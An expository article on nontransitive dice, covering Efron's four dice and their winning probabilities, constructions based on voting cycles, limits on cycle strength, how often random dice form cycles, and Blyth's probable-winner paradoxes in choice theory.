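# Nontransitive dice: Efron's dice and cycles in "more likely to win"

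## What are nontransitive dice, and how can each die beat the next?

Nontransitive dice are sets of dice in which each die is more likely than not to roll higher than the next, and the last is more likely than not to roll higher than the first. The best-known set consists of four dice that the American statistician Bradley Efron invented in the 1960s. Martin Gardner made them famous in December 1970 through his "Mathematical Games" column in *Scientific American*. The Polish mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła had described the effect in 1959, without mentioning dice. The subject belongs to elementary probability, but it also matters to decision theory because people often compare two uncertain options by asking which is likelier to turn out better, and such comparisons may not produce a ranking.

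### Terms

Die A's *winning probability* against die B is the probability that A shows the higher number when both are rolled independently. A *beats* B if this probability is above one half. Independence means that the result of one die doesn't affect the probabilities for the other, so the probability of any pair of results is the product of the two separate probabilities. Cherry, in *Efron's Dice*, a teaching note from the University of Waterloo, warns that independence is an idealisation that often causes trouble in practice, though two dice thrown separately come close to it. The *expected value* of a fair die is the average of its faces, which its average roll approaches over many throws.

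A relation is *transitive* if it holds between A and C whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "beats" is not, and a set of dice is nontransitive when its "beats" relation forms a cycle. Many papers use the term "intransitive dice". Poddiakov (2018) notes in *Intransitive Machines* that mathematicians treat the two words as synonyms here, although logicians distinguish them. In logic, a strictly intransitive relation never carries over from the first two pairs to the third, while a nontransitive one only fails to carry over in some cases.

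In *Intransitive Dice*, Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues (2016) count A as beating B if A wins more often than it loses, even if ties keep its winning probability below one half. For Efron's dice, this is equivalent to requiring a winning probability above one half, because no number appears on more than one die and so two different dice can't tie.

### Efron's four dice

| Die | Faces | Expected value |
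|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2.67 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.33 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability 2/3. B always shows 3, so A beats it by rolling a 4, which appears on four of A's six faces. B beats C whenever C rolls a 2, which appears on four of C's six faces.

C can beat D in two ways. C shows a 6 with probability 1/3 and then always wins. C shows a 2 with probability 2/3 and then wins only if D shows a 1, which has probability 1/2. The probability that C beats D is therefore 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

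The same method gives D's chance of beating A. D rolls a 5 half the time, and a 5 beats every face of A. Otherwise D rolls a 1, which wins only if A shows a 0, and that happens with probability 1/3. D therefore wins with probability 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3.

Two of the six pairs of dice lie outside the cycle. C beats A with probability 5/9. It wins whenever it rolls a 6 (probability 1/3), and it also wins when it rolls a 2 and A rolls a 0 (2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9). B and D are even, since B always rolls a 3 and D is equally likely to roll a 5 or a 1. The table below gives the probability that the die in each row beats the die in each column.

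| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 2/3 | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| **B** | 1/3 | – | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| **C** | 5/9 | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |
| **D** | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | – |

Efron's four dice form a cycle in which each die beats the next with the same probability, which Rooney (2025) calls a balanced set in *Winning Probabilities of Balanced and Nontransitive n-tuples of Dice*. For four dice, the highest possible shared probability is 2/3. The table also contains a shorter, unbalanced cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. C, D and A are transitive, since C beats D, D beats A, and C beats A. The relation among Efron's dice is therefore nontransitive but not intransitive in the logicians' strict sense.

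Other face numbers also work. *Efron's Dice*, Weisstein's entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, shows a second set with the same 2-to-1 odds and a third in which ties can occur. With the third set, players roll again after a tie, and each die beats the next at odds of 11 to 6.

### The second player's edge

In a betting game with these dice, one player chooses a die, the other chooses from the remaining three, and the higher roll wins. The first player could take the strongest die in a transitive set, but with Efron's dice the second player can always choose one that wins two rolls in three: D against A, A against B, B against C, and C against D. If each player bets one dollar per roll, the first player loses an average of 33 cents a roll. Over eleven rolls, the second player wins the majority about 88% of the time.

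The trick is a good swindle because the offer to choose first sounds generous. *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) describes it as an apparent first mover's advantage offered to an unsuspecting victim. The investor Warren Buffett reportedly tried the trick on Bill Gates, according to *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018).

The second player's edge depends entirely on seeing the first player's choice. Suppose instead that each player has a full set, that both choose in secret, and that a tie counts as half a win. A player can then toss a coin and take B on heads and D on tails. If the opponent has chosen A, B wins with probability 1/3 and D with probability 2/3, which averages to one half. If the opponent has chosen C, the probabilities are reversed and the average is the same. Against B or D, either die has an even chance. No choice of die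 therefore gives the opponent an advantage, even if the opponent knows the strategy.

Hulko and Whitmeyer (2017), in *A Game of Nontransitive Dice*, credit Christopher Rump with the first study of this simultaneous game, in a 2001 article that found all of its optimal strategies. They follow from the table of winning probabilities. A safe mixture must not lose on average to B, so it must contain A at least as often as C; it must not lose on average to D, so it must contain C at least as often as A. Call their common probability *x*. The same reasoning applied to an opponent who plays A or C requires the probability of B to exceed that of D by exactly *x*/3. Since the four probabilities add up to 1, the optimal strategies are:

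- A with probability *x*
- B with probability 1/2 − 5*x*/6
- C with probability *x*
- D with probability 1/2 − 7*x*/6

*x* can take any value from 0 to 3/7. At *x* = 0, the player chooses B or D with equal probability. At *x* = 3/7, the player never chooses D and mixes the three dice of the shorter cycle, choosing A and C with probability 3/7 each and B with probability 1/7. Rump also analysed the game in which each player chooses two dice.

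A player of Efron's dice has to randomise because every die in the set loses to another. Some other collections include a die that never loses on average. Hulko and Whitmeyer studied a game in which each player may pick any *n*-sided die whose faces are whole numbers from 1 to *n* and whose average is (*n* + 1)/2, the same as that of the standard die 1, 2, …, *n*. If a win scores 1 and a tie scores one half, a face showing *d* scores (*d* − 1/2)/*n* on average against the standard die, because it is higher than *d* − 1 of that die's faces and equal to one. Averaging over all the faces of the rival die gives exactly one half, so the standard die is evenly matched with every die in the game. When *n* is above 3, every other die loses to at least one die. For example, the four-sided die 1, 1, 4, 4 loses to 2, 2, 2, 4, which scores 9/16 against it. Two players who each settle on one die can therefore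 be in equilibrium only if both choose the standard one.

### Why the wins can run in a circle

In rock–paper–scissors, the cycle is a convention of the game. A cycle among dice is more surprising because the numbers on them have an order, with 6 above 5 and 5 above 4. Poddiakov explains the difference with pencils. "Longer than" is transitive for single pencils, but when every pencil in one set is compared with every pencil in another, "longer more often than" can run in a circle among several sets. A die is likewise a set of numbers, and its probability of beating another die comes from counting the pairs of faces in which its number is higher.

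The count does not depend on how much a die wins by. As Rooney points out, only the relative order of the numbers matters, so doubling every number on all four dice would not change how often each die wins. If C had the faces 600, 600, 2, 2, 2, 2, its expected value would rise above 200, but B, which never rolls more than 3, would still beat it two times in three.

In Efron's dice, A beats B by one point in two thirds of the rolls and loses by three points in the other third. On average A finishes a third of a point behind, which is the gap between their expected values of 2.67 and 3. B beats C in the same way, winning often and narrowly against a die with a higher average. The other two links agree with the averages, since C is a third of a point ahead of D on average, and D is a third of a point ahead of A. The four average margins, −1/3, −1/3, +1/3 and +1/3, add up to zero, as average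 margins around any cycle must. Expected values cannot rank dice in a circle because each die has only one. They put C first, B and D level, and A last, and Cherry notes how far this ranking differs from the one by pairwise wins.

The cycle holds only between pairs of dice. Poddiakov remarks that rolling a whole nontransitive set at once does not reveal it. When all four of Efron's dice are rolled together, C and D each have a 1/3 probability of showing the highest number, A has 2/9 and B has 1/9. B is the least likely to win this contest, although it beats C twice as often as it loses when only those two are rolled.

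A stricter comparison rules out cycles. Die A *stochastically dominates* die B if, for every number, A is at least as likely as B to roll that number or higher, and for some number more likely. Dominance is transitive because if A's chance of rolling 4 or higher is at least as great as B's, and B's is at least as great as C's, then A's is at least as great as C's, and the same holds for every other number. When ties are impossible, a six-sided die that dominates another also beats it in a direct contest, because two copies of the same die are evenly matched and the dominating die is in effect a copy of the other with some faces raised and none lowered.

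None of Efron's dice dominates another. The table gives each die's chance of rolling at least the number at the head of the column.

| Die | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| D | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In any two rows, each die is more likely than the other to reach some number. B is more likely than A to reach 3, for example, and A is more likely than B to reach 4. This must be true in any cycle of three dice. If A were at least as likely as B to reach every number, it would do at least as well as B against any third die. Since B beats C, A would beat C too, but in a cycle C beats A.

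### Building a set from Condorcet's voters

The eighteenth-century French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet found that majority votes can form a cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking. For example, if three voters rank candidates X, Y and Z in the orders X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

David MacIver turned this election into dice in a blog post, *Nontransitive dice are unsurprising*. Each die has one low number (from 1 to 3), one middle number (4 to 6) and one high number (7 to 9), each on two opposite faces. The low numbers follow the first voter's ranking, so X gets the highest of them and Z the lowest. The middle numbers follow the second voter's ranking, and the high numbers follow the third's.

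| Die | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Y | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Z | 1 | 5 | 9 |

X and Y land in the same band in a third of all rolls, and X then wins in two bands out of three, just as it wins two votes out of three. In the other two thirds, the die in the higher band wins, and each die is equally likely to be the higher one. X therefore beats Y with probability (1/3 × 2/3) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 5/9. The same calculation holds for Y against Z and for Z against X, so the set is balanced.

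The construction explains both the cycle and why it is weaker than the one in the vote. All three voters judge the same pair of candidates, whereas independent dice land in the same band only a third of the time, and the other rolls reduce the majority from 2/3 to 5/9. The three numbers on each die add up to 15, so every die has an expected value of 5 and unequal averages cannot be the cause of the cycle.

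The numbers on the three dice also appear in an older source, as the columns of the Lo Shu, the ancient Chinese magic square with rows 4-9-2, 3-5-7 and 8-1-6. In *Meta-intransitive Systems of Independent Random Variables and Fractals*, Lebedev (2024) believes that Moon and Moser were the first to notice that the columns form a cycle. They were thinking of contests between sports teams, with each number representing one player's strength. Gardner later used the rows, which also form a cycle with winning probability 5/9.

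### From iron bars to dice, 1959 to 1972

Conrey and colleagues describe a short 1959 note by Steinhaus and Trybuła as the first observation that three independent random quantities can each be more likely than not to exceed the next in a circle. Trybuła supplied the details and proofs in longer papers that followed. The practical example came from the strength of materials. As Lebedev retells it, three factories make iron bars of the same size and shape, and an engineer tests the bars in pairs to see which one breaks. Bars from the first factory may break more often than bars from the second, those from the second more often than those from the third, and those from the third more often than those from the first. All three results are then sound, but they don't identify a weakest factory because there isn't one.

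Efron devised his dice a few years before Gardner's column, "The Paradox of the Nontransitive Dice and the Elusive Principle of Indifference". According to *A Central Limit Theorem for intransitive dice* (2023), the column seems to have been the first publication of any such chain of dice. Some later papers credit Efron with discovering the whole phenomenon, but the mathematics first appeared in the 1959 note. After Gardner's column, the statistician Colin Blyth applied such cycles to choosing between uncertain options in "Some Probability Paradoxes in Choice from Among Random Alternatives", published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1972.

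## How strong can the cycle be, and how common is it?

Each of Efron's four dice beats the next in two rolls out of three, while each of the three dice built from Condorcet's voters beats the next in only five out of nine. Mathematicians now know the strongest possible cycle for any number of dice. They also know how often random dice form a cycle, which depends heavily on how the dice are chosen.

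### The limit for three dice

Three dice with adjustable odds show how strong a cycle can be. B always shows 3. A shows 4 with probability *p* and otherwise 1. C shows 2 with probability *p* and otherwise 5. A beats B when A shows 4, and B beats C when C shows 2, so each wins with probability *p*. C beats A when C shows 5 (probability 1 − *p*), or when C shows 2 and A shows 1 (probability *p*(1 − *p*)), so C wins with probability 1 − *p*².

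Raising *p* strengthens the first two links and weakens the third. At *p* = 2/3 the links are 2/3, 2/3 and 5/9, the same as in the shorter cycle among Efron's dice. The weakest link is strongest when all three are equal, which means *p* = 1 − *p*², so *p* = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. In *On the paradox of three random variables*, Trybuła (1961) proved that no three dice can have a stronger weakest link.

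Trybuła's result also covers cycles whose links have unequal probabilities. As stated in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020), three probabilities above one half can form a cycle exactly when the smallest plus the product of the other two is at most 1. Efron's shorter cycle lies on the boundary because 5/9 + (2/3 × 2/3) = 1, and strengthening one of its links would require weakening another. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand calculate that only about 9% of triples with all three probabilities above one half meet this condition.

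Fair dice can approach Trybuła's limit of about 0.618 but never reach it, because the limit is irrational and fair dice give only rational probabilities. Thirteen-sided dice with *p* = 8/13 come close, with winning probabilities of 0.615, 0.615 and 0.621 around the cycle. Hur and Kim had conjectured that a balanced set of three fair dice could not exceed 1/2 + 1/9, or about 0.611. Kim, Kim, Lee and colleagues disproved this in *Balanced Nontransitive Dice* (2024) by showing that every fraction between 1/2 and Trybuła's limit is the winning probability of some balanced set. Rooney gives a small example with winning probability 3/5, in which the first die has faces 2, 4, 5, 13, 14, the second has 1, 3, 10, 11, 12, and every face of the third is from 6 to 9.

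### Longer cycles

The same design works for longer cycles. One die always shows the same middle number, and every other die shows either a lower number or a higher one. In Efron's set, B is the constant die. C, D and A roll low numbers of 2, 1 and 0 with probabilities 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3, and otherwise roll high numbers of 6, 5 and 4. C's low and high numbers are each one more than D's, and D's are each one more than A's.

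Suppose a die rolls low with probability *s* and the next die in the cycle rolls low with probability *t*. The first die loses only when it rolls low and the next die rolls high, which has probability *s*(1 − *t*). This probability is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 for C against D, and 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 for D against A.

In a balanced set with winning probability *p*, the constant die must beat a die that rolls low with probability *p* and lose to one that rolls low with probability 1 − *p*. Across the dice in between, the probability of rolling low must fall from *p* to 1 − *p*. More dice allow smaller steps, and so a higher *p*. But somewhere in the cycle, a die that rolls low at least half the time must face one that rolls low at most half the time. The first die loses when it rolls low and the second rolls high, which happens with probability at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. So *p* cannot exceed 3/4 in a cycle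 of this kind, however many dice it contains.

No other design does better. For *n* dice, the highest possible shared winning probability is 1 − 1/(4cos²(π/(*n* + 2))).

| Number of dice | Limit |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.618 |
| 4 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.692 |
| 6 | 0.707 |
| 10 | 0.732 |
| 20 | 0.745 |

Trybuła (1965), in *On the paradox of n random variables*, had already determined the limit implicitly, through a set of equations. Rooney credits the explicit formula to a 2010 paper in Russian by Bogdanov, and a second, geometric proof to Komisarski in 2021. Rooney adds a proof that fair dice can achieve every rational probability above one half up to the limit, for any number of dice. The limit is rational only for four dice, so fair dice can attain it only in cycles of four.

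### The weakest possible cycles

Two *n*-sided dice have *n*² pairs of faces, so the smallest winning probability above one half is 1/2 + 1/*n*² for even *n* and 1/2 + 1/(2*n*²) for odd *n*. Easlick (2026), in *Cycles and Symmetries of Non-Transitive Dice with Minimal and Uniform Winning Advantages*, asked when every link in a cycle can be this weak, using dice with faces from 1 to *n*. Three such dice exist for every *n* from 7 upwards, and from 9 upwards they can also avoid ties. With nine sides, for example, each of these dice beats the next in 41 of the 81 pairs:

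- 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 9, 9, 9, 9
- 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 7, 7, 7, 7
- 2, 4, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6

Dice with three, four or five sides have no such cycle of any length. For six sides, Easlick searched all 462 possible dice by computer and found exactly two cycles of six dice, and none longer. One is 1-1-2-5-5-5, 1-3-4-4-4-4, 2-2-2-3-6-6, 1-1-2-5-5-6, 1-3-3-4-4-4, 2-2-3-3-3-6, in which each die beats the next, and the last beats the first, in 19 of the 36 pairs of faces. Easlick conjectures that six is the only number of sides that equals the length of the longest such cycle. For 7 to 12 sides, the searches found cycles with one more die than each die has sides.

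### Tournaments and games for three players

A *tournament* is a record of which die beats which for every pair in a set, including the pairs that a single cycle leaves out. Moon and Moser showed in 1967 that dice can realise every possible tournament.

The construction from Condorcet's voters gives one way to see this. To make X beat Y, we can add two voters. One ranks X first, Y second and the other candidates below them. The second ranks those other candidates in the reverse order, followed by X and then Y. The two voters cancel out on every pair except X and Y, where X gains two votes. Doing this for each pair produces any desired pattern of majorities, and each voter then becomes a band of numbers with one number on each die. Seven dice would need 42 faces each by this method. Easlick cites a construction by Angel and Davis that would need at most eight faces per die.

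Some tournaments allow a three-player betting game in which two opponents choose their dice and the third player then picks one that beats both. The puzzle designer Oskar van Deventer made a set of seven dice for which this is always possible. Each number in the table appears on two faces, and every win has probability 5/9.

| Die | Numbers | Beats |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 14, 17 | B, C, E |
| B | 7, 10, 16 | C, D, F |
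| C | 5, 13, 15 | D, E, G |
| D | 3, 9, 21 | A, E, F |
| E | 1, 12, 20 | B, F, G |
| F | 6, 8, 19 | A, C, G |
| G | 4, 11, 18 | A, B, D |

The advantage applies to each opponent separately. Against A and B, the third player should take G, but G rolls higher than both in the same round only 11 times in 27. A set needs at least 19 dice to contain, for any three of them, another die that beats each one.

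### Rolling more than once

The mathematician James Grime needed only five dice for a three-player game, because the third player also decides whether everyone rolls once or twice. Futility Closet's *Grime Dice* (2025) gives the faces. Each die has only two different numbers:

| Die | Lower number | Higher number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 on three faces | 7 on three faces |
| B | 1 on two faces | 6 on four faces |
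| C | 0 on one face | 5 on five faces |
| D | 4 on five faces | 9 on one face |
| E | 3 on four faces | 8 on two faces |

With one roll, the dice form two cycles. In the first, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, D beats E and E beats A. In the second, A beats C, C beats E, E beats B, B beats D and D beats A. When players add up two rolls, the second cycle reverses, and the first stays the same except that D now beats C.

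Adding two rolls of each die can reverse which die is favored, because a sum depends on the sizes of the numbers as well as their order. On one roll, D beats A with probability 7/12, largely because D's usual 4 is higher than A's 2. Over two rolls, D's total is usually 8, while A's most likely total is 9, and A wins with probability 85/144, or about 59%.

Yakusheva (2026) found in *Nontransitivity in Trybula triplets* that the strongest cycle of three dice also reverses when each player adds two rolls. With the numbers used at the start of this section, B then beats A with probability 0.618, C beats B with the same probability, and A beats C with probability 0.507. If each player instead keeps the higher of two rolls, the cycle disappears and C beats both A and B.

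In *Maximally Nontransitive Dice*, Buhler, Graham and Hales (2018) compared the dice 2-6-7, 1-5-9 and 3-4-8 by their totals over repeated rolls. The cycle runs in its original direction for one or four rolls, and in the opposite direction for two, five or eight. For three, six, seven, and nine or more rolls, the dice form an ordinary ranking, with 2-6-7 at the top and 3-4-8 at the bottom.

With other dice, the likely winners keep changing as the number of rolls grows. Buhler and colleagues proved that for any number of dice, there is a set that passes through every possible tournament infinitely often. The dice must have equal expected values, since otherwise the die with the higher expected value eventually becomes the likely winner. In their construction, the difference between two players' totals follows an almost symmetrical bell curve around zero, but it can take only evenly spaced values,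 such as −17, −7, 3, 13 and 23. Because 3 is closer to zero than −7, a positive difference is slightly more likely. Each extra roll shifts these values, so the advantage moves back and forth between the players. The construction gives different pairs of dice different spacings so that the shifts produce every combination of winners.

### How often random dice form a cycle

Conrey and colleagues asked how common cycles are among *n*-sided dice with faces from 1 to *n* and the same total as the standard die. There are 32 such six-sided dice, which make 4,960 sets of three. Ties occur in 2,627 of these sets, 1,756 form a ranking and 577 form a cycle. For larger dice they drew 10,000 random triples of each size:

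| Sides | Triples with a tie | Triples forming a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.2% | 19.3% |
| 20 | 8.6% | 22.7% |
| 30 | 5.6% | 23.6% |
| 50 | 3.1% | 24.5% |

The proportion of cycles has been conjectured to tend to 1/4. Deciding the three contests by fair coin flips would give the same figure, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. If so, knowing that A beats B and B beats C would barely help predict whether A beats C.

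One quarter is also the highest possible rate. Let *x* be the share of all dice that a given die beats. If ties are negligible, three dice form either a ranking, in which one die beats both others, or a cycle, in which none does. The probability of a ranking is therefore three times the average of *x*². Because *x* averages one half, the average of *x*² is at least 1/4, so at least three quarters of triples are rankings. Cycles reach one quarter only if almost every die beats about half of the others.

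Polymath, an open online collaboration, proved in *The Probability That a Random Triple of Dice Is Transitive* (2022) that almost every die does so in a closely related model. Conrey and colleagues treated the dice 1-1-4-4 and 1-2-3-4 as equally likely. Polymath counted each order of the faces separately, which makes 1-2-3-4 four times as likely because its faces have 24 possible orders, while those of 1-1-4-4 have six.

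The proof works by scoring each number *j* from 1 to *n* against a given die A. The score is the number of A's faces that *j* beats, counting ties as one half, minus the *j* − 1/2 faces it would beat on the standard die. These scores add up to zero, and a rival die B beats A exactly when the scores of B's faces have a positive sum. That sum combines many random scores with an average of zero, so it should be positive about as often as negative. The hard step was showing that this remains true when B's total is fixed. *The Intransitive Dice Kernel* (Sah and Sawhney, 2023) then proved the conjecture for the original model and showed that the probability of a tie between two dice shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

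### Why the total matters

Without the fixed total, cycles are very rare. Conrey and colleagues found three cycles in a sample of 1,000 triples of 50-sided dice. *A Central Limit Theorem for intransitive dice* proves that when all faces are independent draws from the same distribution, the probability of a cycle tends to zero as the number of faces grows. The proof covers every continuous distribution and many discrete ones.

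Polymath's scores explain the difference. The number of pairs in which B beats A is the sum of B's scores plus a quantity that depends only on B's total. The sum of the scores typically varies by about *n*, but unrestricted totals vary by about *n*^(3/2). For 100-sided dice, that is roughly 100 against 1,000. The die with the higher total is therefore nearly always more likely to win, and the dice can be ranked by total. Cycles become common only when the totals are equal, because the sums of the scores then determine which die is more likely to win.

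Equal totals alone do not make cycles common. When Conrey and colleagues kept the total but allowed faces above *n*, only 13 of 1,000 triples of 20-sided dice formed a cycle. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* offers an explanation that applies to dice whose faces come from a continuous distribution. A face's strength depends on its percentile, the share of other faces it can be expected to beat. If all numbers in a range are equally likely, percentiles rise in step with the numbers, so dice with equal totals also have equal percentile totals. Under a bell curve, dice with equal totals can have different percentile totals. The probability that the die with the higher percentile total is the favorite then tends to 1, and cycles disappear. The same happens for any other non-uniform distribution that meets some mild conditions, so the figure of one quarter describes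 a rather special kind of random die.

### Four dice are not coin flips

Conrey and colleagues also conjectured that all tournaments on any fixed number of these dice become equally likely. Four dice have 64 possible tournaments: 24 are rankings, 24 contain a cycle through all four dice, and 16 consist of a three-dice cycle and one die that beats all the others or loses to all of them. If all 64 were equally likely, the first two types would each occur 37.5% of the time. Their samples seemed consistent with this, but 1,000 sets of each size were too few to detect a small departure. Later experiments by Polymath found rankings about 39% of the time.

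Cornacchia and Hązła (2020), in *Intransitive dice tournament is not quasirandom*, proved that the excess exists for dice whose faces can take any value between 0 and 1. It arises because some pairs of dice resemble each other, so a die that beats one is more likely to beat the other. Let *y* be the share of dice that beat both C and D. It averages 1/4, as with coin flips, but it varies from pair to pair, which raises the average of *y*² above 1/16. The average of *y*² is the probability that A and B each beat both C and D. When that happens, the four dice form a ranking, regardless of who wins between A and B or between C and D. There are six ways to choose the top two dice, so the probability of a ranking is above 6/16, or 37.5%.

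Four-dice cycles exceed their coin-flip probability by the same amount, and the 16 remaining tournaments are correspondingly rarer. Sah and Sawhney extended the result to both models with whole-number faces. They found that among a large number of dice, almost all the probability falls on a tiny minority of tournaments, although every tournament remains possible. Some patterns still match coin flips exactly in the limit. For example, the probability that five random dice form a cycle in a given order tends to 1/32.

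By contrast, *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* considers elections in which many voters rank the candidates at random. With three candidates, majority votes form a cycle about 9% of the time. If all the pairwise votes are nearly tied, this rises to 25%, and every possible set of pairwise winners becomes equally likely for any number of candidates.

Cycles among random dice are also weak. Cornacchia and Hązła note that one typical die beats another with a probability that exceeds one half by order 1/*n*. In the betting game, the second player would need on the order of *n* rolls to gain one stake on average, compared with three for Efron's dice.

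## What did Blyth show about pairwise choice, and is it irrational to prefer the likely winner?

The *probable-winner rule* is to choose, from two gambles, the one more likely to pay more. A player who picks the die most likely to beat an opponent's die follows this rule. Colin Blyth's 1972 paper showed that when people use it to decide what they prefer, their choices between pairs can run in a circle, as they do with Efron's dice. Blyth also showed that an option can win every pairwise comparison and still be the least likely to come out best when all the options are available together.

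### Runners and pies

Blyth's example of a cycle was a set of races between two runners at a time, which Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) discuss in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* Some of Blyth's numbers, read as minutes, give the following times:

- X takes 2 minutes with probability 0.6 and otherwise 5.
- Y always takes 3 minutes.
- Z takes 1 minute with probability 0.4 and otherwise 4.

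X beats Y with probability 0.6, Y beats Z with probability 0.6, and Z beats X with probability 0.64, so someone betting on these races should back X against Y, Y against Z, and Z against X. Blyth then asked why a diner should not choose between pies the same way, if each pie is more likely than not to be tastier than the next.

Blyth's other result is a reversal without a cycle. In *Apple Pie Paradox*, Cherry works through an example from a talk Blyth gave in November 1972. A diner scores each slice of pie from 1 to 6. Apple always scores 3. Blueberry scores 1 with probability 0.51 and 5 with probability 0.49. Cherry pie scores 2 with probability 0.56, and 4 or 6 with probability 0.22 each.

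In pairs, apple beats blueberry with probability 0.51 and cherry with probability 0.56. Cherry beats blueberry with probability 0.618, because it wins whenever blueberry scores 1, or when blueberry scores 5 and cherry scores 6. The pairwise results are transitive, with apple first, cherry second and blueberry last.

When all three pies are on offer, there are five possible rankings:

| Blueberry's score | Cherry's score | Probability | Order, best first |
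|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.286 | apple, cherry, blueberry |
| 1 | 4 or 6 | 0.224 | cherry, apple, blueberry |
| 5 | 2 | 0.274 | blueberry, apple, cherry |
| 5 | 4 | 0.108 | blueberry, cherry, apple |
| 5 | 6 | 0.108 | cherry, blueberry, apple |

Blueberry is best with probability 0.382, cherry with probability 0.332 and apple with probability 0.286, which is the reverse of the pairwise order. Apple comes second about half the time, and then it beats one of the other two pies without being the best of the three. Blueberry is best most often, but it is also worst 51% of the time. The average scores give a third order, with cherry at 3.32, apple at 3 and blueberry at 2.96.

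Suppose the diner always picks the pie most likely to be the best of those available. The diner takes apple when the only other choice is blueberry, but switches to blueberry when the cafeteria also has cherry. Blyth imagined a customer explaining such a switch at the counter. The switch violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that adding an option should not change the choice between the options already there.

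### Why the menu matters

The same reversal happens in elections. Saari (1986), in *The Source of Some Paradoxes from Social Choice and Probability*, gives an example with nine voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | *c* | *a* | *b* |
| 3 | *b* | *a* | *c* |
| 2 | *a* | *b* | *c* |

If each voter names one favourite, *c* gets four votes, *b* three and *a* two. In pairwise votes, *a* beats *b* by six votes to three and *c* by five to four, while *b* beats *c* by five to four. Each lunch in the pie example is like one voter, and *a* resembles apple because most voters put it second.

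Saari proved that, with three or more candidates, any order of first-choice totals can occur together with any choice of winner for each pair, including winners that form a cycle. Three candidates can be ranked in six ways, and the shares of voters holding each ranking must add up to one, so five of the six shares can vary freely. This is enough to set the two independent shares of first choices and the three pairwise majorities separately.

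With Efron's dice, adding options can reverse the order of A and C twice. C beats A in a direct contest with probability 5/9. If B also rolls, A becomes the favourite, with a 4/9 chance of the highest number against 1/3 for C and 2/9 for B. C's chance falls because B, which always shows 3, now wins the rolls where C shows 2 and A shows 0. If D rolls as well, C is again more likely to win than A. D shows a 5 half the time, which halves A's chance but doesn't change C's, because C now wins only with a 6.

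In any fixed set of dice, each die has a single probability of winning, so the dice can always be ranked by that probability. Cycles arise only when people combine choices from different sets, such as A or B, B or C, and C or A.

### What the rule ignores

Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, use a fund manager to show how a cycle could arise at work. The manager rewards whoever picks the portfolio that earns most. There are three portfolios, with independent payoffs:

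| Portfolio | Payoff |
|---|---|
| A | 4 with probability 2/3, otherwise 1 |
| B | 3 for certain |
| C | 5 with probability 1/3, otherwise 2 |

A beats B and B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 5/9, as in the shorter cycle among Efron's dice. All three portfolios have an average payoff of 3. An employee competing with a colleague for the reward should prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, since each choice gives the better chance of winning.

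A client who receives the payoff is in a different position. *Expected utility theory*, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, gives each outcome a number for how good it is and ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of these numbers. For a client whose utility is the square root of the payoff, A is worth 1.67, B 1.73 and C 1.69, so the client ranks B first, C second and A third. Other clients may rank them differently, but expected utilities, like expected values, can never form a cycle.

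The economist Pavlo Blavatskyy worked out what a person's preferences must be like if they follow the probable-winner rule everywhere. In the version that Blavatskyy (2006) published as *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner*, the rule follows from four conditions:

- *Solvability*: if one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.
- *Convexity*: a gamble preferred to each of two others is also preferred to any mixture of them.
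- *Symmetry*: a technical condition that makes the strength of preference balance between better and worse gambles.
- *Fanning-in*: when the best or the worst outcome is almost certain, it hardly matters which other outcome has the small remaining probability.

The list does not include transitivity. The first three conditions allow a formula that covers several theories of choice. For each pair of outcomes, *x* from the first gamble and *y* from the second, the formula multiplies the pair's probability by a score *ψ*(*x*, *y*), which changes sign if *x* and *y* are swapped. The first gamble is preferred if the sum of these products is positive.

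Expected utility theory uses the score *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*), where *u* is the person's utility, so the sum is the difference between the two expected utilities. The probable-winner rule uses 1 if *x* is better, −1 if it is worse and 0 if they are equal, so the sum is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. *Regret theory*, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, uses similar scores but gives extra weight to large differences, so a gap between 1 and 5 counts for more than the gaps from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 5 together. Under the probable-winner rule the larger gap counts for less than the two smaller ones together, because each gap scores 1.

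Blavatskyy also showed, in a 2004 working paper, that the rule cannot produce a cycle if all the gambles share the same three possible outcomes. Cycles become possible with four or more outcomes.

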